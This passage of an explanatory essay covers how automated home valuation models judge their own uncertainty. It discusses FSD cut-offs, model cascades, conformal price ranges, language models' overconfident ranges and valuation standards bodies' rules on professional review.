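The score also doesn't measure how large the misses are. Two estimates can both score 85 even though one would miss by 12% in a bad case and the other by 60%. An FSD has the same weakness unless errors are normally distributed. Locus, a newer score, is meant to address this by predicting a high quantile of the loss. A 10% band is also much narrower than a lender needs if its loan is only 60% of the estimate.

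### What a cut-off achieves

Kennedy shows what happened when AVMetrics grouped one model's values in South Carolina by the FSD the model had given them. Some of the groups were:

| FSD | Homes | Average error | Within 10% | More than 20% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,125 | 3.3% | 96.6% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 547 | 7.1% | 80.1% | 4.8% |
| 13 | 232 | 12.7% | 61.6% | 10.8% |
| 15 | 140 | 13.7% | 50.0% | 6.4% |
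| 20 | 52 | 19.3% | 44.2% | 19.2% |

Estimates with a lower forecast standard deviation (FSD) tended to be more accurate. Kennedy suggests that a cautious user might accept values with an FSD of 12 or less, which keeps 76.4% of the 5,019 homes. The accepted values had an average error of 5.3%, compared with about 7.8% for all the homes and 16.1% for those above the cut-off. Overvaluations of more than 20% made up 2.9% of the accepted values and about 13% of the rest.

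The FSDs were less good at predicting the size of the errors, though, overstating it for the best estimates and understating it for the worse ones. If errors were normally distributed, an FSD of 7% would mean an average error of about 5.6%, but the actual average was 3.3%. An FSD of 13% would mean an average of 10.4%, but the actual average was 12.7%. At 13%, more values than expected were still within 10% of the benchmark, so some of the misses must have been very large to raise the average that much. This matters little to a lender that only wants to decline the worst quarter of estimates, but it matters more to one that wants to compare the expected error with the cost of an appraisal.

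### Where to put the cut-off

In 1970, C. K. Chow, an engineer working on machines that recognised printed characters, gave the classic rule for when a program should refuse to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) states the rule this way. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for refusing, the program should refuse when the probability of its most likely answer is no more than 1 − c. For example, if a blurred character is a 3 with probability 85% and an 8 with probability 15%, guessing "3" has an expected penalty of 0.15, so the program should refuse if the penalty for refusing is 0.10.

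Lowering the penalty for refusing leads to more refusals and fewer errors among the remaining answers. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, prove a version of this trade-off between error and coverage for models that predict a whole range of outcomes. As the penalty falls, the best possible rule never accepts more cases, and its error on accepted cases never rises. A confidence score used in practice can break this pattern if it ranks the cases badly.

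Chow's rule needs some adjustment for prices, because an estimate is almost never exactly right. The usual substitute for the probability of being right is the conditional variance, which measures how much prices vary among homes with the same recorded characteristics x:

σ²(x) = E[ (price − f(x))² | x ]

Here f(x) is the average price of such homes. If the user's loss is the squared error, f(x) is the best possible estimate, and its expected loss is σ²(x).

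A lender that wants the model to value 80% of homes should accept the 80% with the lowest variance, since swapping any of them for a declined home would raise the average loss or leave it unchanged. Pugnana and colleagues report that Zaoui and colleagues showed this in 2020. If the lender instead knows the cost of declining a home, it doesn't need to fix a share in advance. Cheng and colleagues prove that it should decline a home when the variance σ²(x) exceeds that cost, c(x), which can differ from home to home.

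The theory starts from a model that already gives the best possible estimate, which no AVM does. In practice the expected squared error has two parts:

σ²(x) + (model's estimate − f(x))²

The extra part is small for an ordinary house with many similar sales nearby, but it may be enormous for a converted chapel. Dombry and Zaoui also show that a wrong decision to accept or decline does more harm the further a case's true uncertainty is from the cut-off. Misjudging a home with a true FSD of 12.5% hardly matters when the cut-off is 12%. Accepting the chapel could do a lot of harm, so a written exclusion is still useful alongside a score.

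### Putting the cost in dollars

An invented example shows why the cost should vary from home to home. Suppose that each dollar of error costs a lender 2 cents on average, through bad loans and lost customers, and that a human valuation costs $600. With normal errors, the average error is about 0.8 times the FSD, so the expected cost of relying on the model is

0.02 × 0.8 × FSD × value

The lender should decline when this exceeds $600, or when

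FSD > $37,500 / value

| Value of home | Decline above an FSD of |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 25% |
| $400,000 | 9.4% |
| $750,000 | 5% |
| $1.2 million | 3.1% |

A single cut-off of 12% would be wrong for almost all of these homes. It would accept a $1.2 million home with an FSD of 8%, saving a $600 fee but incurring an expected error cost of $1,536. It would decline a $150,000 home with an FSD of 15%, so the lender would spend $600 to avoid an expected cost of $360. Comparing the fee with the expected cost of error assumes that the human valuation has no error. The more error it has, the higher each home's cut-off should be.

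The result also depends on whether the lender cares about percentage errors or dollar errors. A tester who reports the average percentage error will prefer one FSD cut-off for every home, because that keeps the average low. A lender whose losses are in dollars should be stricter with expensive homes, even if this raises its average percentage error. It helps to know which error each cut-off was meant to reduce before comparing them.

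A lender with good back-tests can replace the factor of 0.8 with its model's actual record. For a $400,000 home, a $600 appraisal is worth paying for once the average error exceeds 7.5%. In the South Carolina test, the average error was 7.1% for estimates with an FSD of 10 and 8.6% for those with an FSD of 11. The lender should accept an estimate with an FSD of 10, even though it would decline one under the formula. If every home in the test were worth $400,000, following the formula would lead to 547 unnecessary appraisals, or 11% of all the homes. For a $1.2 million home, the average error would have to be below 2.5%. No group had an error that low, so a person should value every home at that price.

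The example also assumes that every dollar of error costs the same in either direction, but a mortgage lender loses much more when a home turns out to be worth less than the loan. Cagan proposes a "right-tail" score for this, the probability that the model has not overvalued the home by more than a chosen margin. The program divides the margin by the FSD and looks up the result in a table of past errors. For a home with an FSD of 10%, a loan of 80% of the estimate gives a margin of 25%, or 2.5 times the FSD. With normal errors, the chance that the loan exceeds the home's value is then about 0.6%. If the loan is 90% of the estimate, the margin is 11% and the chance is about 13%. The estimate and its FSD are the same in both cases, so the cut-off should depend on the loan as well as the home.

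### Passing a request from model to model

When one model's estimate fails the cut-off, a lender can try a second model, then a third, before ordering an appraisal. It stops when an estimate meets the cut-off or no models are left. Lenders call this a cascade. ICE runs its eight models this way and reorders them each month based on their performance.

Cascades can value many homes that a single model would decline. Kennedy looked at 129,000 homes for which the best model in a test had its lowest confidence. The second-best model returned high-confidence values for 38,000 of them, about 29%, and those values tested well. A low score from one model doesn't always mean that a home is hard for every model to value, and a lender with only one AVM probably pays for some appraisals that a second AVM would have made unnecessary.

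AVMetrics sells a table that ranks models by county, property type and price tier, so a cascade can begin with the model that has done best on similar homes. In a Los Angeles example with nine combinations of property type and price tier, no model ranked among the top five in all nine. In some other combinations, no model was good enough to use.

But a cascade can also accept homes that it should decline. Suppose a lender's cut-off is an FSD of 10%, and eight models all have a true FSD of 12% on a particular home. Each model's reported FSD is an estimate, which we can assume varies around 12% with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A single model would then wrongly pass the home about 16% of the time, by reporting an FSD below 10%. If the models' errors are independent, at least one of the eight would do so about 75% of the time. The lender would see an FSD under 10% and have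 no reason to suspect that the other models had reported higher ones.

Choosing the most confident of the eight has the same flaw. The lowest FSD would average about 9.2%, although all the models are equally bad at valuing the home. Real models share much of their data, so their mistakes are not independent and the effect is smaller. The effect is larger if one vendor systematically overstates its model's accuracy, because that model will be chosen more often than it should be. Even among one company's models, a user who always took the highest score would sometimes pass over the more accurate one. ICE describes SafeValue as its most accurate model, but SafeValue's score never exceeds 95, while Choice Value, which ICE has tuned to return as many values as possible, can score 99.

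He and colleagues deal with part of this by calibrating each model's scores. They fit a curve that converts raw scores to a common standard, and only then choose the most confident value. That should remove the advantage of a consistently optimistic model, but it doesn't remove the effect of picking the luckiest of eight scores. Even if each model's scores are right on average, the lowest FSD can still be too low. The lender has to back-test the whole cascade to find out how accurate the chosen values are.

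Some lenders apparently had little evidence of this kind. In August 2020 the rating agency Moody's lowered its assessment of a J.P. Morgan company that buys mortgages. Kennedy attributes this largely to the company's cascade practices and the lack of data on how they performed.

The lender could also combine the estimates. *Method for combining house price forecasts* (Bradley, Gordon and McManus, 2003), a Freddie Mac patent, gives more weight to the more precise ones. A common way to do this is to weight each estimate by 1/FSD². If one model returns $400,000 with an FSD of 8% and another returns $440,000 with an FSD of 12%, the combined value is about $412,000. An overconfident model still gets too much weight, but it no longer determines the value alone. The lender also sees that the models disagree by $40,000, which it would not learn from a cascade that stopped at the first model.

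### How well a program can predict its own errors

This approach depends on telling good estimates from bad ones before the home sells. Pollestad, Næss and Oust tested this in *Towards a Better Uncertainty Quantification in Automated Valuation Models* (2024), using 51,747 apartment sales in Oslo. They built three AVMs and compared three basic ways of estimating uncertainty and three combinations of them.

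One method trains a second model to predict the size of the AVM's error, as in the Virginia Beach article. Another trains many copies of the AVM on random resamples of the sales and measures how much their estimates for the same apartment differ. A third predicts a low and a high price for each apartment and uses the gap between them. With an AVM built from boosted trees, all three measures had a moderate positive correlation with the size of the actual errors and a high correlation with one another. The differences between copies worked best for most apartments, but the gap between low and high prices worked better for larger and more expensive ones.

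Even perfect FSDs would have only a moderate correlation with the size of the errors. If half the homes in a city had a true FSD of 5% and the other half 15%, and the model reported these figures exactly, the correlation would be about 0.51, assuming normal errors. Many of the uncertain estimates would still land close to the sale price by luck. A better test is to group the estimates by their scores and check the errors in each group, as Kennedy did. Oslo apartments are also a fairly easy case because flats in one city are more alike than farmhouses, so the same methods may do worse elsewhere.

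Later research examines how users can apply such measures. *Harnessing uncertainty* (Pollestad and Oust, 2025) tested whether the measures help buyers avoid risky purchases. Arne Johan Pollestad's staff page at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology lists a 2026 doctoral thesis on uncertainty in AVMs, a working paper on weighting several valuations by their uncertainty, and a 2026 paper on judging the condition of interiors from images. Such image analysis could help with homes whose confidence score is poor because the AVM lacks facts that a visitor would notice.

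Even with better scores, lenders would still decline many estimates that were fine. In South Carolina, about 46% of the values with an FSD above the cut-off of 12 were within 10% of the benchmark, as were half of those with an FSD of 15. A lender that declined every value above the cut-off would have ordered 1,184 appraisals, with no way to know in advance which of those homes the model had already valued reasonably well.

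## The case for always giving a value, with an honest range

In South Carolina, nearly half of the estimates that a cut-off would have rejected were within 10% of the benchmark. Some people conclude that a model should always give an estimate with a range and let the user decide whether the estimate is good enough.

Banks, like tax assessors, can't always skip an asset. A bank that monitors 10,000 mortgages needs to know the total value of the homes securing them. If the model declines to value 1,500 of the homes, the bank has to use old prices for them or leave out the homes whose values it knows least about. Poor individual estimates can still add up to a good total. If the homes are worth about the same and each estimate errs independently with a standard deviation of 15%, the total has a standard deviation of only 15% / √10,000, or 0.15%. Errors that all the homes share, such as those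 from a market fall that the model missed, do not cancel.

A range can also be more useful than no answer. Suppose the model values the farmhouse on twelve acres at $400,000, with a 90% range of $240,000 to $560,000. An owner who wants to borrow $280,000 will need an appraisal. But an owner who wants $60,000 is asking for a quarter of the low end of the range, so the lender could reasonably approve the loan without one. If the model had declined, both owners would have paid for an appraisal. The lender is better placed than the model's vendor to decide how much uncertainty is too much, because the vendor usually doesn't know the size of the loan. Bastos and Paquette (2024), in *On the uncertainty of real estate price predictions*, suggest that a bank could take the lower end of the range as a conservative value.

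All this assumes that the range is honest, meaning that about 90% of sale prices fall within their 90% ranges. Statisticians call this share "coverage", but the AVM industry also uses that word for the hit rate, so "range coverage" is clearer here.

### Building a range from past errors

Split conformal prediction is a way to build such ranges around the estimates of any model. It has four steps:

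1. Divide past sales into two parts, train the model on one and hold out the other.
2. Run the model on each held-out sale and record the size of its error, here as a share of the estimate.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Call that error q, and attach it to both sides of each new estimate.

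The range is then

estimate × (1 − q) to estimate × (1 + q)

Suppose a lender holds out 19 sales and wants 90% ranges, so α is 0.10. The errors, in percent, are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 18, 21 and 38. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th error is 21%. A new home estimated at $400,000 gets a range of $316,000 to $484,000.

If the new home is like the 19 held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 20 errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The price falls outside the range only if the new home's error is larger than the 18th-smallest held-out error, which puts it in one of the last two places. The chance of a price inside the range is therefore at least 18/20, or 90%. Bastos and Paquette also give an upper limit for n held-out homes. If no two errors are equal, range coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

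The argument holds even if the errors don't follow a normal curve and the model is poor. A program that valued every home at $300,000 would also get valid 90% ranges, but they would be too wide to be useful. So a vendor who advertises 90% range coverage should also state how wide the ranges are.

The method needs at least nine held-out sales for a 90% range and 99 for a 99% range. With fewer, position k lies beyond the end of the list and the range is infinite. Many more are better, because the guarantee is an average over all the sets of sales that a lender might have held out, and any one set may produce ranges that are too narrow. By a formula that Bastos and Paquette quote, about one in twenty sets of 19 sales would produce 90% ranges that contain less than 77% of later prices. With 999 sales, the 77% rises to about 88%.

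The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new home was as likely to turn up among the held-out sales as any of the homes that did. A change in the market breaks this assumption. A change in the kind of home may also break it, for example if a bank calibrates its ranges on homes that sold and applies them to homes whose owners have stayed for thirty years.

### How an average hides bad ranges

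Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all homes. Suppose a lender values 900 flats and 100 lakeside cottages. If the ranges contain the sale price for 855 flats (95%) and 45 cottages (45%), they are right for 900 of the 1,000 homes, which matches the stated 90%. But each cottage's range is also labelled 90%, even though it is more likely to miss the sale price than to contain it.

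*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 survey, cites a proof that when characteristics such as floor area vary continuously, no method can guarantee, for every possible home, a 90% chance that the range contains its price without further assumptions, unless the ranges are infinitely wide. There may be no past sale with exactly the same characteristics as a given home, so the data alone can't rule out an extraordinary price for it.

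A lender can get a guarantee for each district or property type by calculating a separate q for each one. But each group then needs enough held-out sales of its own, and thin segments cause the same problem for written limits.

Hjort and colleagues compared several ways of making ranges more even across a city. They used 26,362 apartment sales in Oslo from 2016 and 2017, randomly divided into equal parts for training boosted trees, calculating the ranges and testing them. They tried four ways of scoring an error:

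| Error score | Range around each estimate |
|---|---|
| Error in kroner | The same width in kroner for every flat |
| Error divided by the estimate | The same percentage for every flat |
| Error divided by its predicted size | Wider where floor area and month of sale point to larger errors |
| Distance outside a predicted low-to-high range | Follows the low and high prices that the model predicts for each flat |

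For each score, they calculated q from held-out sales in four ways. The first weighted all sales in the city equally, and the second used only sales in the flat's district. The third gave nearby sales more weight, halving it at 800 metres, and the fourth used only sales within a kilometre.

For the city as a whole, all 16 combinations gave ranges that contained the sale price close to 90% of the time. Dividing the error by the estimate gave the narrowest ranges, with a median width of about 32% of the sale price. For a flat worth $400,000, that is a range of roughly $336,000 to $464,000.

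The differences appeared when Hjort and colleagues looked at smaller areas. Range coverage was generally most uneven with errors in kroner and one q for the whole city. Calculating q by district worked best when they checked the results by district, as expected. When they instead divided the city into a grid of 20 by 20 cells, about half of which contained any sales, the two methods based on distance did better. The score based on predicted low and high prices gave fairly uniform coverage even with a single q, so they generally prefer it.

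These results are encouraging, but Oslo flats were an easy test. The split was random, so the test sales came from the same two years as the held-out ones, and the exchangeability assumption nearly held by design. Hjort and colleagues also averaged the gaps in range coverage across areas, which can hide very poor coverage in one district. The grid results are noisy too, because about 8,800 test sales in about 200 cells leave an average of only 44 per cell. With that few sales, range coverage would vary by four or five percentage points by chance.

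San Francisco was harder. Bastos and Paquette used 8,249 sales from 2020 to 2023, nearly all of them houses, and trained boosted trees to predict a low and a high price for each. Without a conformal correction, the "90%" ranges contained only 78% of prices. With it they contained 90%, but the median width rose from 45% of the sale price to 62%, and the widest ranges were about five times the price. Bastos and Paquette then sorted the houses by floor area:

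| Houses by floor area | Prices inside the 90% range | Median width |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | 93% | 64% |
| Middle third | 92% | 59% |
| Largest third | 85% | 64% |

Relative to price, the ranges for the largest houses were no wider than those for the smallest, but they missed the actual price about twice as often. A user who judged the estimates by the width of their ranges would have had no warning of this. The ranges were much more reliable for houses in their first year on the market. Those houses were harder to value, but their ranges were wider and contained the actual price 90% of the time, as intended.

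A range can also come from the model itself, without any record of its past errors. In *Uncertainty in Automated Valuation Models* (2020), Krause, Martin and Fix, who worked at Zillow, compared model-based ranges with ranges based on past errors, using a large set of home sales. The model-based ranges did better except at the very highest confidence levels, though the size of the difference depended on the kind of model, the geographic divisions and how the data were filtered. The exception matters to lenders who worry mainly about rare, very large losses, because they need the highest confidence levels. Bastos and Paquette's correction combines both approaches by taking the model's range for each house and widening it based on the model's past errors.

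### Better data instead of more refusals

People who want a value for every home can also argue that declining treats missing information as permanent. Suppose an area has 100 old houses that look identical in the records. Eighty are sound and worth $400,000, and 20 have rotten roofs and are worth $300,000. A model without data on the roofs values them all at about $380,000, which is 27% too high for the houses with rotten roofs. An honest 90% range has to reach down to $300,000 for all 100 houses, and a cautious lender might decline every one of them. If someone supplies the condition of each roof, the model can value both groups well, and there is little reason to decline any of them.

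Old houses in San Francisco seem to have this problem. Their ranges were wider than those of newer houses, and Bastos and Paquette attributed the difficulty to renovations that their data didn't record.

Vendors have begun to get such facts from photographs. In October 2026, Clear Capital (2026) added condition and quality to its AVM, using image-recognition software from Restb.ai. Its model had previously treated every home as being in average condition. In the company's own test, the new version placed 3.81% more values within 10% of market value. The announcement doesn't give the starting figure or the number of homes. If 80% of values were within 10% before, the new figure would be about 83% or 84%, depending on whether the company meant percent or percentage points. That would be a useful gain, but about one home in six would still be valued more than 10% too high or too low.

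Independent evidence suggests that software can judge a building's condition from pictures. In *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment* (2026), the best of several open models rated buildings in 1,281 street-view images for paint, windows, structure and maintenance. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the average human rating, the same as a typical human rater's. Street-view images don't show the interior, though, including the kitchen and any damp. The choice of language model may matter less than having the pictures. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (2026) describes a price model that combines property records, listing text and photographs. Stronger language models barely reduced its error when the image processing stayed the same.

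Recent photographs would help with the house with the rotten roof. Clear Capital uses condition data where available, but an owner who wants a home-equity loan may not have listed the house for decades, so recent photographs may not exist. Photographs would do little for the flat with one bidder or the converted chapel.

### Price ranges from language models

Anyone can now ask a general-purpose language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, what a house is worth and how sure it is. For *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, researchers tested this on 1,000 homes in each of four markets. They gave each language model ten comparable homes, half of them nearby and half with similar characteristics, and asked for a price and a 90% range. For comparison, they built conformal ranges around the estimates of boosted trees. The share of prices inside the ranges was:

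| Model | King County (US) | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 40% | 37% | 47% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 58% | 51% | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 26% | 40% | 1% |
| Boosted trees, conformal | 91% | 91% | 86% | 85% |

The language models were badly overconfident. In King County, GPT-4o-mini's ranges were less than a third as wide as those of boosted trees, even though its average error was higher, at 18.6% against 13.8%. In Beijing, where prices had moved sharply over the period, even the boosted trees fell short.

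Overconfidence also affects estimates of things other than house prices. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several language models general estimation questions and found that their 99% ranges contained the right answer only 65% of the time on average. A conformal correction raised the share to 99%.

The same correction should work for homes. Split conformal prediction needs only a list of estimates and the matching sale prices, so ordinary users could apply it, although the appraisal study treats it as out of their reach on the grounds that conformal prediction requires access to a language model's internals. A lender could use the model to estimate the prices of 500 recently sold homes, record the errors and calculate q as before. The sales should be more recent than the model's training data, which may otherwise include the prices and make the errors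 look too small. The lender would also have to repeat the exercise whenever the supplier changed the model.

The language models in the appraisal study are well out of date, and their successors may give better ranges, but recent tests don't settle whether they do. *MacroLens* (Trirat, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Flash and three other language models on the recorded characteristics of 1,000 American properties. GPT-5.1 had an average error of 23% on rents, against 34% for boosted trees, but on sale prices its error was 184%, against 77% for boosted trees. Boosted trees had an average error of about 21% in Cook County, so something about the *MacroLens* price data is probably unusual, and the results are weak evidence about ordinary houses.

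*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on questions from American household surveys. Boosted trees still came first on most tasks, with the leading language models close behind, but most of the questions were about matters such as spending and employment. In *AgenticCity-Bench* (2026), an AI agent using GPT-5.5 forecast property prices in Washington slightly better than repeating the previous year's figures, although the test covered only four map tiles. Neither study tested price ranges for single homes, so a lender should check a new model's ranges against sales before using them.

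### Whether a range protects the person who reads it

The chapel is the hardest case for this view. Because the held-out sales include no chapels, the model may give it a large house's range, just as it may give it a large house's confidence score. The user sees a figure such as "$510,000 to $690,000, 90% confidence", in the same format as for any other home, although no evidence supports the 90%. If the model had declined, the user would at least have known that something was wrong. Ranges are therefore least trustworthy for the assets that people most want a warning about. The misses among San Francisco's largest houses suggest that the problem isn't confined to chapels.

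People may also ignore the range. Loan software that divides the loan by the home's value needs one number, so an employee may enter only the midpoint. A homeowner who hopes to sell for $480,000 may remember only the top of the range. The studies of Oslo and San Francisco tested the ranges but didn't measure how often readers ignore them. Tax assessors can't base a tax bill on a range, so a range mainly helps them decide which houses staff should look at first.

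Supporters of ranges can reply that a wide range may itself trigger a refusal. A lender could program its software to use the low end of the range instead of the midpoint, and to order an appraisal whenever the loan exceeds 80% of that figure. For the home with a range of $316,000 to $484,000, the limit would be about $253,000. No employee would have to interpret the range, and the owner who wanted a small loan would still get it without an appraisal.

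The conformal guarantee doesn't specify how many of the misses are prices below the range, which a lender mostly fears, so the lender should calculate a separate lower limit from the model's overvaluations. A lender that accepts only narrow ranges also can't assume that those ranges contain the price 90% of the time. Suppose 70% of homes have narrow ranges that contain the price 88% of the time, and 30% have wide ranges that contain it 95% of the time. The average is about 90%, but the lender gets 88%. To correct for this, it can apply its acceptance rule to the held-out sales too and calculate q from those that pass.

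With a rule like this in place, a range works much like a confidence score with a cut-off that depends on the loan. The remaining disagreement is about homes like the chapel, where the mathematics supports declining. If a lender treats converted buildings as a separate type of property and has fewer than nine held-out sales of them, the conformal method gives the chapel a 90% range with no upper limit and no useful lower one, which is effectively the same as declining to value it.

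## The case for a qualified valuer answering for every value

The professional bodies that set standards for valuers treat the converted chapel and the ordinary flat alike. They regard a model's estimate as only an input, however narrow its range. It becomes a valuation when a qualified person judges that it suits the asset and the purpose, and accepts responsibility for the result. If the valuer isn't satisfied, nobody may rely on the estimate, so the valuer decides when to decline. *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement*, from RICS, the British-based body for surveyors, argues that a surveyor has to assume responsibility because an AI system cannot.

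### What valuers must do before relying on a model

The International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC) writes voluntary global standards. Its *International Valuation Standards* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, defines an AVM as a model that works "without the valuer applying professional judgement" over it, for example by selecting inputs or reviewing outputs. IVSC adds that no such model can produce a valuation that complies with its standards. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a program no longer counts as an AVM once a valuer has properly reviewed its estimate. The important question is how much that review must include.

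Other bodies take the same position. RICS's *AI or Automated Valuation Model* (2025) quotes the body's current rulebook, the Red Book, under which an AVM output does not comply until a valuer has applied professional judgement to it. American appraisers follow the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP). Under official advice on USPAP, reproduced in Working RE's *Advisory Opinion 18 (AO-18)*, an AVM's output "is not, by itself, an appraisal" but can become the basis of one if the appraiser believes it is credible for the specific assignment. The advice dates from 1997, and according to the trade paper NEREJ, the board responsible kept it when it later issued advice on a wider range of software. *European Valuation Standards 2025* (2025), from TEGOVA, a federation of European valuers' associations, requires a qualified valuer for every valuation and describes all valuation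 models as simply tools.

IVSC gives the most specific instructions for the review. A valuer must understand how the model operates, and someone must have tested that its output is accurate enough for the intended use and the type of asset. The valuer also considers whether the model is:

- accurate, meaning free from error
- complete, meaning that it addresses all the features that determine the asset's value
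- timely, meaning that it reflects the market on the valuation date
- transparent, meaning that everyone who relies on it understands how it works and what its limits are

A model can fall short on some of these, but the valuer has to explain and document any significant limitation. If the valuer can't justify it, the valuation doesn't comply. An AVM with no data on condition is incomplete for the house with the rotten roof, though a visit could supply the missing information. For the chapel, the valuer would have to justify using a model with no data on chapels, and probably couldn't. Valuers can therefore use IVSC's rule to decide when to decline, but it contains no figures, so two valuers could reach opposite decisions about the same estimate.

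Under USPAP, an appraiser's results must be credible, which its publisher, The Appraisal Foundation, defines as "worthy of belief". Appraisers must support their results with relevant evidence and logic, to the degree that the intended use requires. This applies to their own opinions too, so an appraiser who lowers a model's $400,000 value to $370,000 on instinct does not meet this standard, however experienced they are. The newest advice on technology is Advisory Opinion 41. Valligent's *Why Advisory Opinion 41 Matters to Real Estate Appraisers* (2026) summarises it as saying that appraisers don't need to be software engineers, but must understand a tool's method well enough to know whether its results are credible.

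RICS has gone furthest in requiring written records. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out rules that have bound RICS members since 9 March 2026. The rules cover AI systems whose output materially affects a surveyor's service, and the definition of AI is broad enough to include an AVM built from boosted trees. A firm must first record why AI is the most appropriate tool for the task. A named surveyor must then accept responsibility for a written decision on whether the output is reliable. The decision must list the assumptions, each concern and the reason for it, and anything that could reduce the concern. If the surveyor decides the output isn't fit for its purpose, the firm must tell the client in writing and explain why.

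IVSC plans to tighten its rules in January 2028. Its *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft* (2026) would remove the definition of an AVM and bar any model from producing a compliant valuation without a valuer's judgement. Valuers would have to agree with the client in advance on any significant use of AI whose reasoning they can't readily explain or verify, and complete quality controls before issuing the report. They would remain responsible for the result. The draft also keeps the duty to understand how the model operates, which is hard to fulfil if nobody can explain the model, though IVSC may mean only a general understanding of the method, as in the American advice. Valuers who report a range would also have to disclose how they derived its boundaries, which would help readers tell a tested 90% range from a guess.

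### Judging a single estimate

A vendor's national error rate is little help in judging an estimate for a farmhouse on twelve acres. Matysiak (2023), in *Assessing the accuracy of individual property values estimated by automated valuation models*, considers what a valuer would need to know to judge a single estimate. European law and TEGOVA's standards let valuers use an AVM as one tool among others, but only if they can satisfy themselves and the client that the AVM's report, inputs and outputs are relevant. A price and a confidence score are not enough to establish this, so Matysiak recommends minimum reporting requirements for AVMs.

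Banks need considerably more information about an AVM than valuers do, including the types of model used and the results of accuracy tests on large batches of homes. A valuer needs enough to judge whether the AVM is useful and accurate as one of their tools. Matysiak suggests that more transparent reports might also benefit vendors, because valuers would accept AVMs more readily.

An invented report on the farmhouse shows how a valuer could apply this approach together with IVSC's four characteristics:

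| The valuer checks | The vendor discloses | For the farmhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the facts are right | Every input, marking those the program filled in | Land area was missing, so the program assumed one acre |
| Whether the evidence is similar | The most influential sales, with dates and distances | Four of the five homes have less than an acre |
| Whether the model works on such homes | Back-test results for the type and area, with the number of sales | Three large errors in 11 sales |
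| How uncertain the estimate is | The FSD or range, and how often past prices fell within it | FSD of 9%, tested only on suburban houses |
| Whether it is up to date | The date of the latest sales in the data | Last month |
| What the model cannot see | A list of missing facts, such as condition | No data on the barns or the roof |

The valuer would reject this estimate at the first row. Without the vendor's disclosures, the valuer would have seen only $400,000 and a confidence score of 91, which would pass many cut-offs.

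A valuer can check some models more easily than others. Hometrack's *Automated property valuations are 20 years old* (2024) describes a British AVM that follows a valuer's own steps of verifying the property, selecting and adjusting comparable sales, and producing a value with a confidence level. A valuer reviewing the result can disagree with a particular comparable. Boosted trees don't base their estimate on a short list of sales, so the valuer has to rely more on the back-test.

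It is therefore odd that RICS doesn't require firms to ask for one. Before buying an AI system, a firm must ask the supplier about its environmental impact, who took part in its development, its compliance with data law, permissions for personal data, the quality and known gaps of the training data, and the supplier's liability. By asking about gaps, the firm might learn that the data include no chapels. But it could ask every required question and still not learn how often the model is off by more than 20%. The firm must also record how far anyone has tested the system in practice, but it could truthfully record that no one has.

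TEGOVA now offers less help with this. Its *European Valuation Standards 2020* included a paper on advanced statistical models, with a section on how valuers should use them, but the 2025 edition lists no such paper among its information papers.

### What signing for a value involves

A valuer can answer for a value without looking at it. RICS accepts that when a firm produces a high volume of AI outputs, a written decision on each one is generally neither necessary nor proportionate. The firm must instead check random samples at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every output. This is hard to reconcile with the Red Book rule unless approving the process counts as applying judgement to each value it produces. API's *IVSC Perspectives Paper AVMs and Residential Valuations* quotes an earlier IVSC paper, which objected that no valuer takes part in creating a fully automated model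 or producing its output. That objection leaves room to argue that a valuer who helped to build the model has done enough.

Checking a random sample of values usually reveals common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a firm issues 10,000 values a month and a surveyor checks 100 of them. If a tenth of the values are badly wrong, the sample will almost certainly show it. But if the only bad values are those of 20 converted buildings, the sample has an 82% chance of including none of them. A lender that back-tests its model already has this kind of evidence, usually from many more homes.

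Reviewing every estimate would give the valuer a chance to spot all 20, but people tend to lean towards a figure they have already seen. *The Architecture of Trust* (Teikari, Jarrell and colleagues, 2025) describes Fannie Mae research in which knowing the agreed sale price led appraisers to value an additional 23% of properties at or above it. A model's estimate might influence a reviewer in the same way. In *Artificial intelligence in real estate valuation and its impact on efficiency* (Müller and Lausberg, 2025), 28 people valued an apartment with either an AI tool or a spreadsheet. The AI tool significantly reduced the time they took and the differences between their values, but it hardly affected accuracy. The participants may have agreed more because the tool made them more consistent or because they all relied on its figure. A firm could test its own reviewers by including some estimates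 it knows are wrong and counting how many they reject.

### Whether standard homes need a valuer

If a valuer has to approve every estimate, an AVM may not value any asset unsupervised. That would be a large change in Britain, where Hometrack says lenders use AVMs for a quarter of mortgage decisions.

The cost is hard to justify for the easiest homes. The South Carolina estimates with an FSD of 7% were already too accurate for a $600 appraisal of a $400,000 home to pay for itself. A desk review is a better prospect, because twenty minutes of a valuer's time at $90 an hour costs $30. If each dollar of error again costs the lender 2 cents, the review pays for itself if it cuts the average error from 3.3% to about 2.9%. Valuers may be able to do that, but Müller and Lausberg's experiment didn't test it, because it compared people using two tools rather than reviewed estimates with unreviewed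 ones.

Valuers' time is also scarce. Teikari and colleagues report that the average American appraiser is over 50 and that fewer people are entering the profession. Reviewing 10,000 standard homes for 20 minutes each takes about 3,300 hours. If a full appraisal takes six hours, valuers could appraise more than 500 farmhouses and chapels in that time. Britain's Valuation Office Agency, which values homes for council tax, describes in *Automated Valuation Model* using a model for first-pass valuations so that experienced valuers can concentrate on the most complex decisions. It initially estimated that this would reduce the cost of a revaluation by a third.

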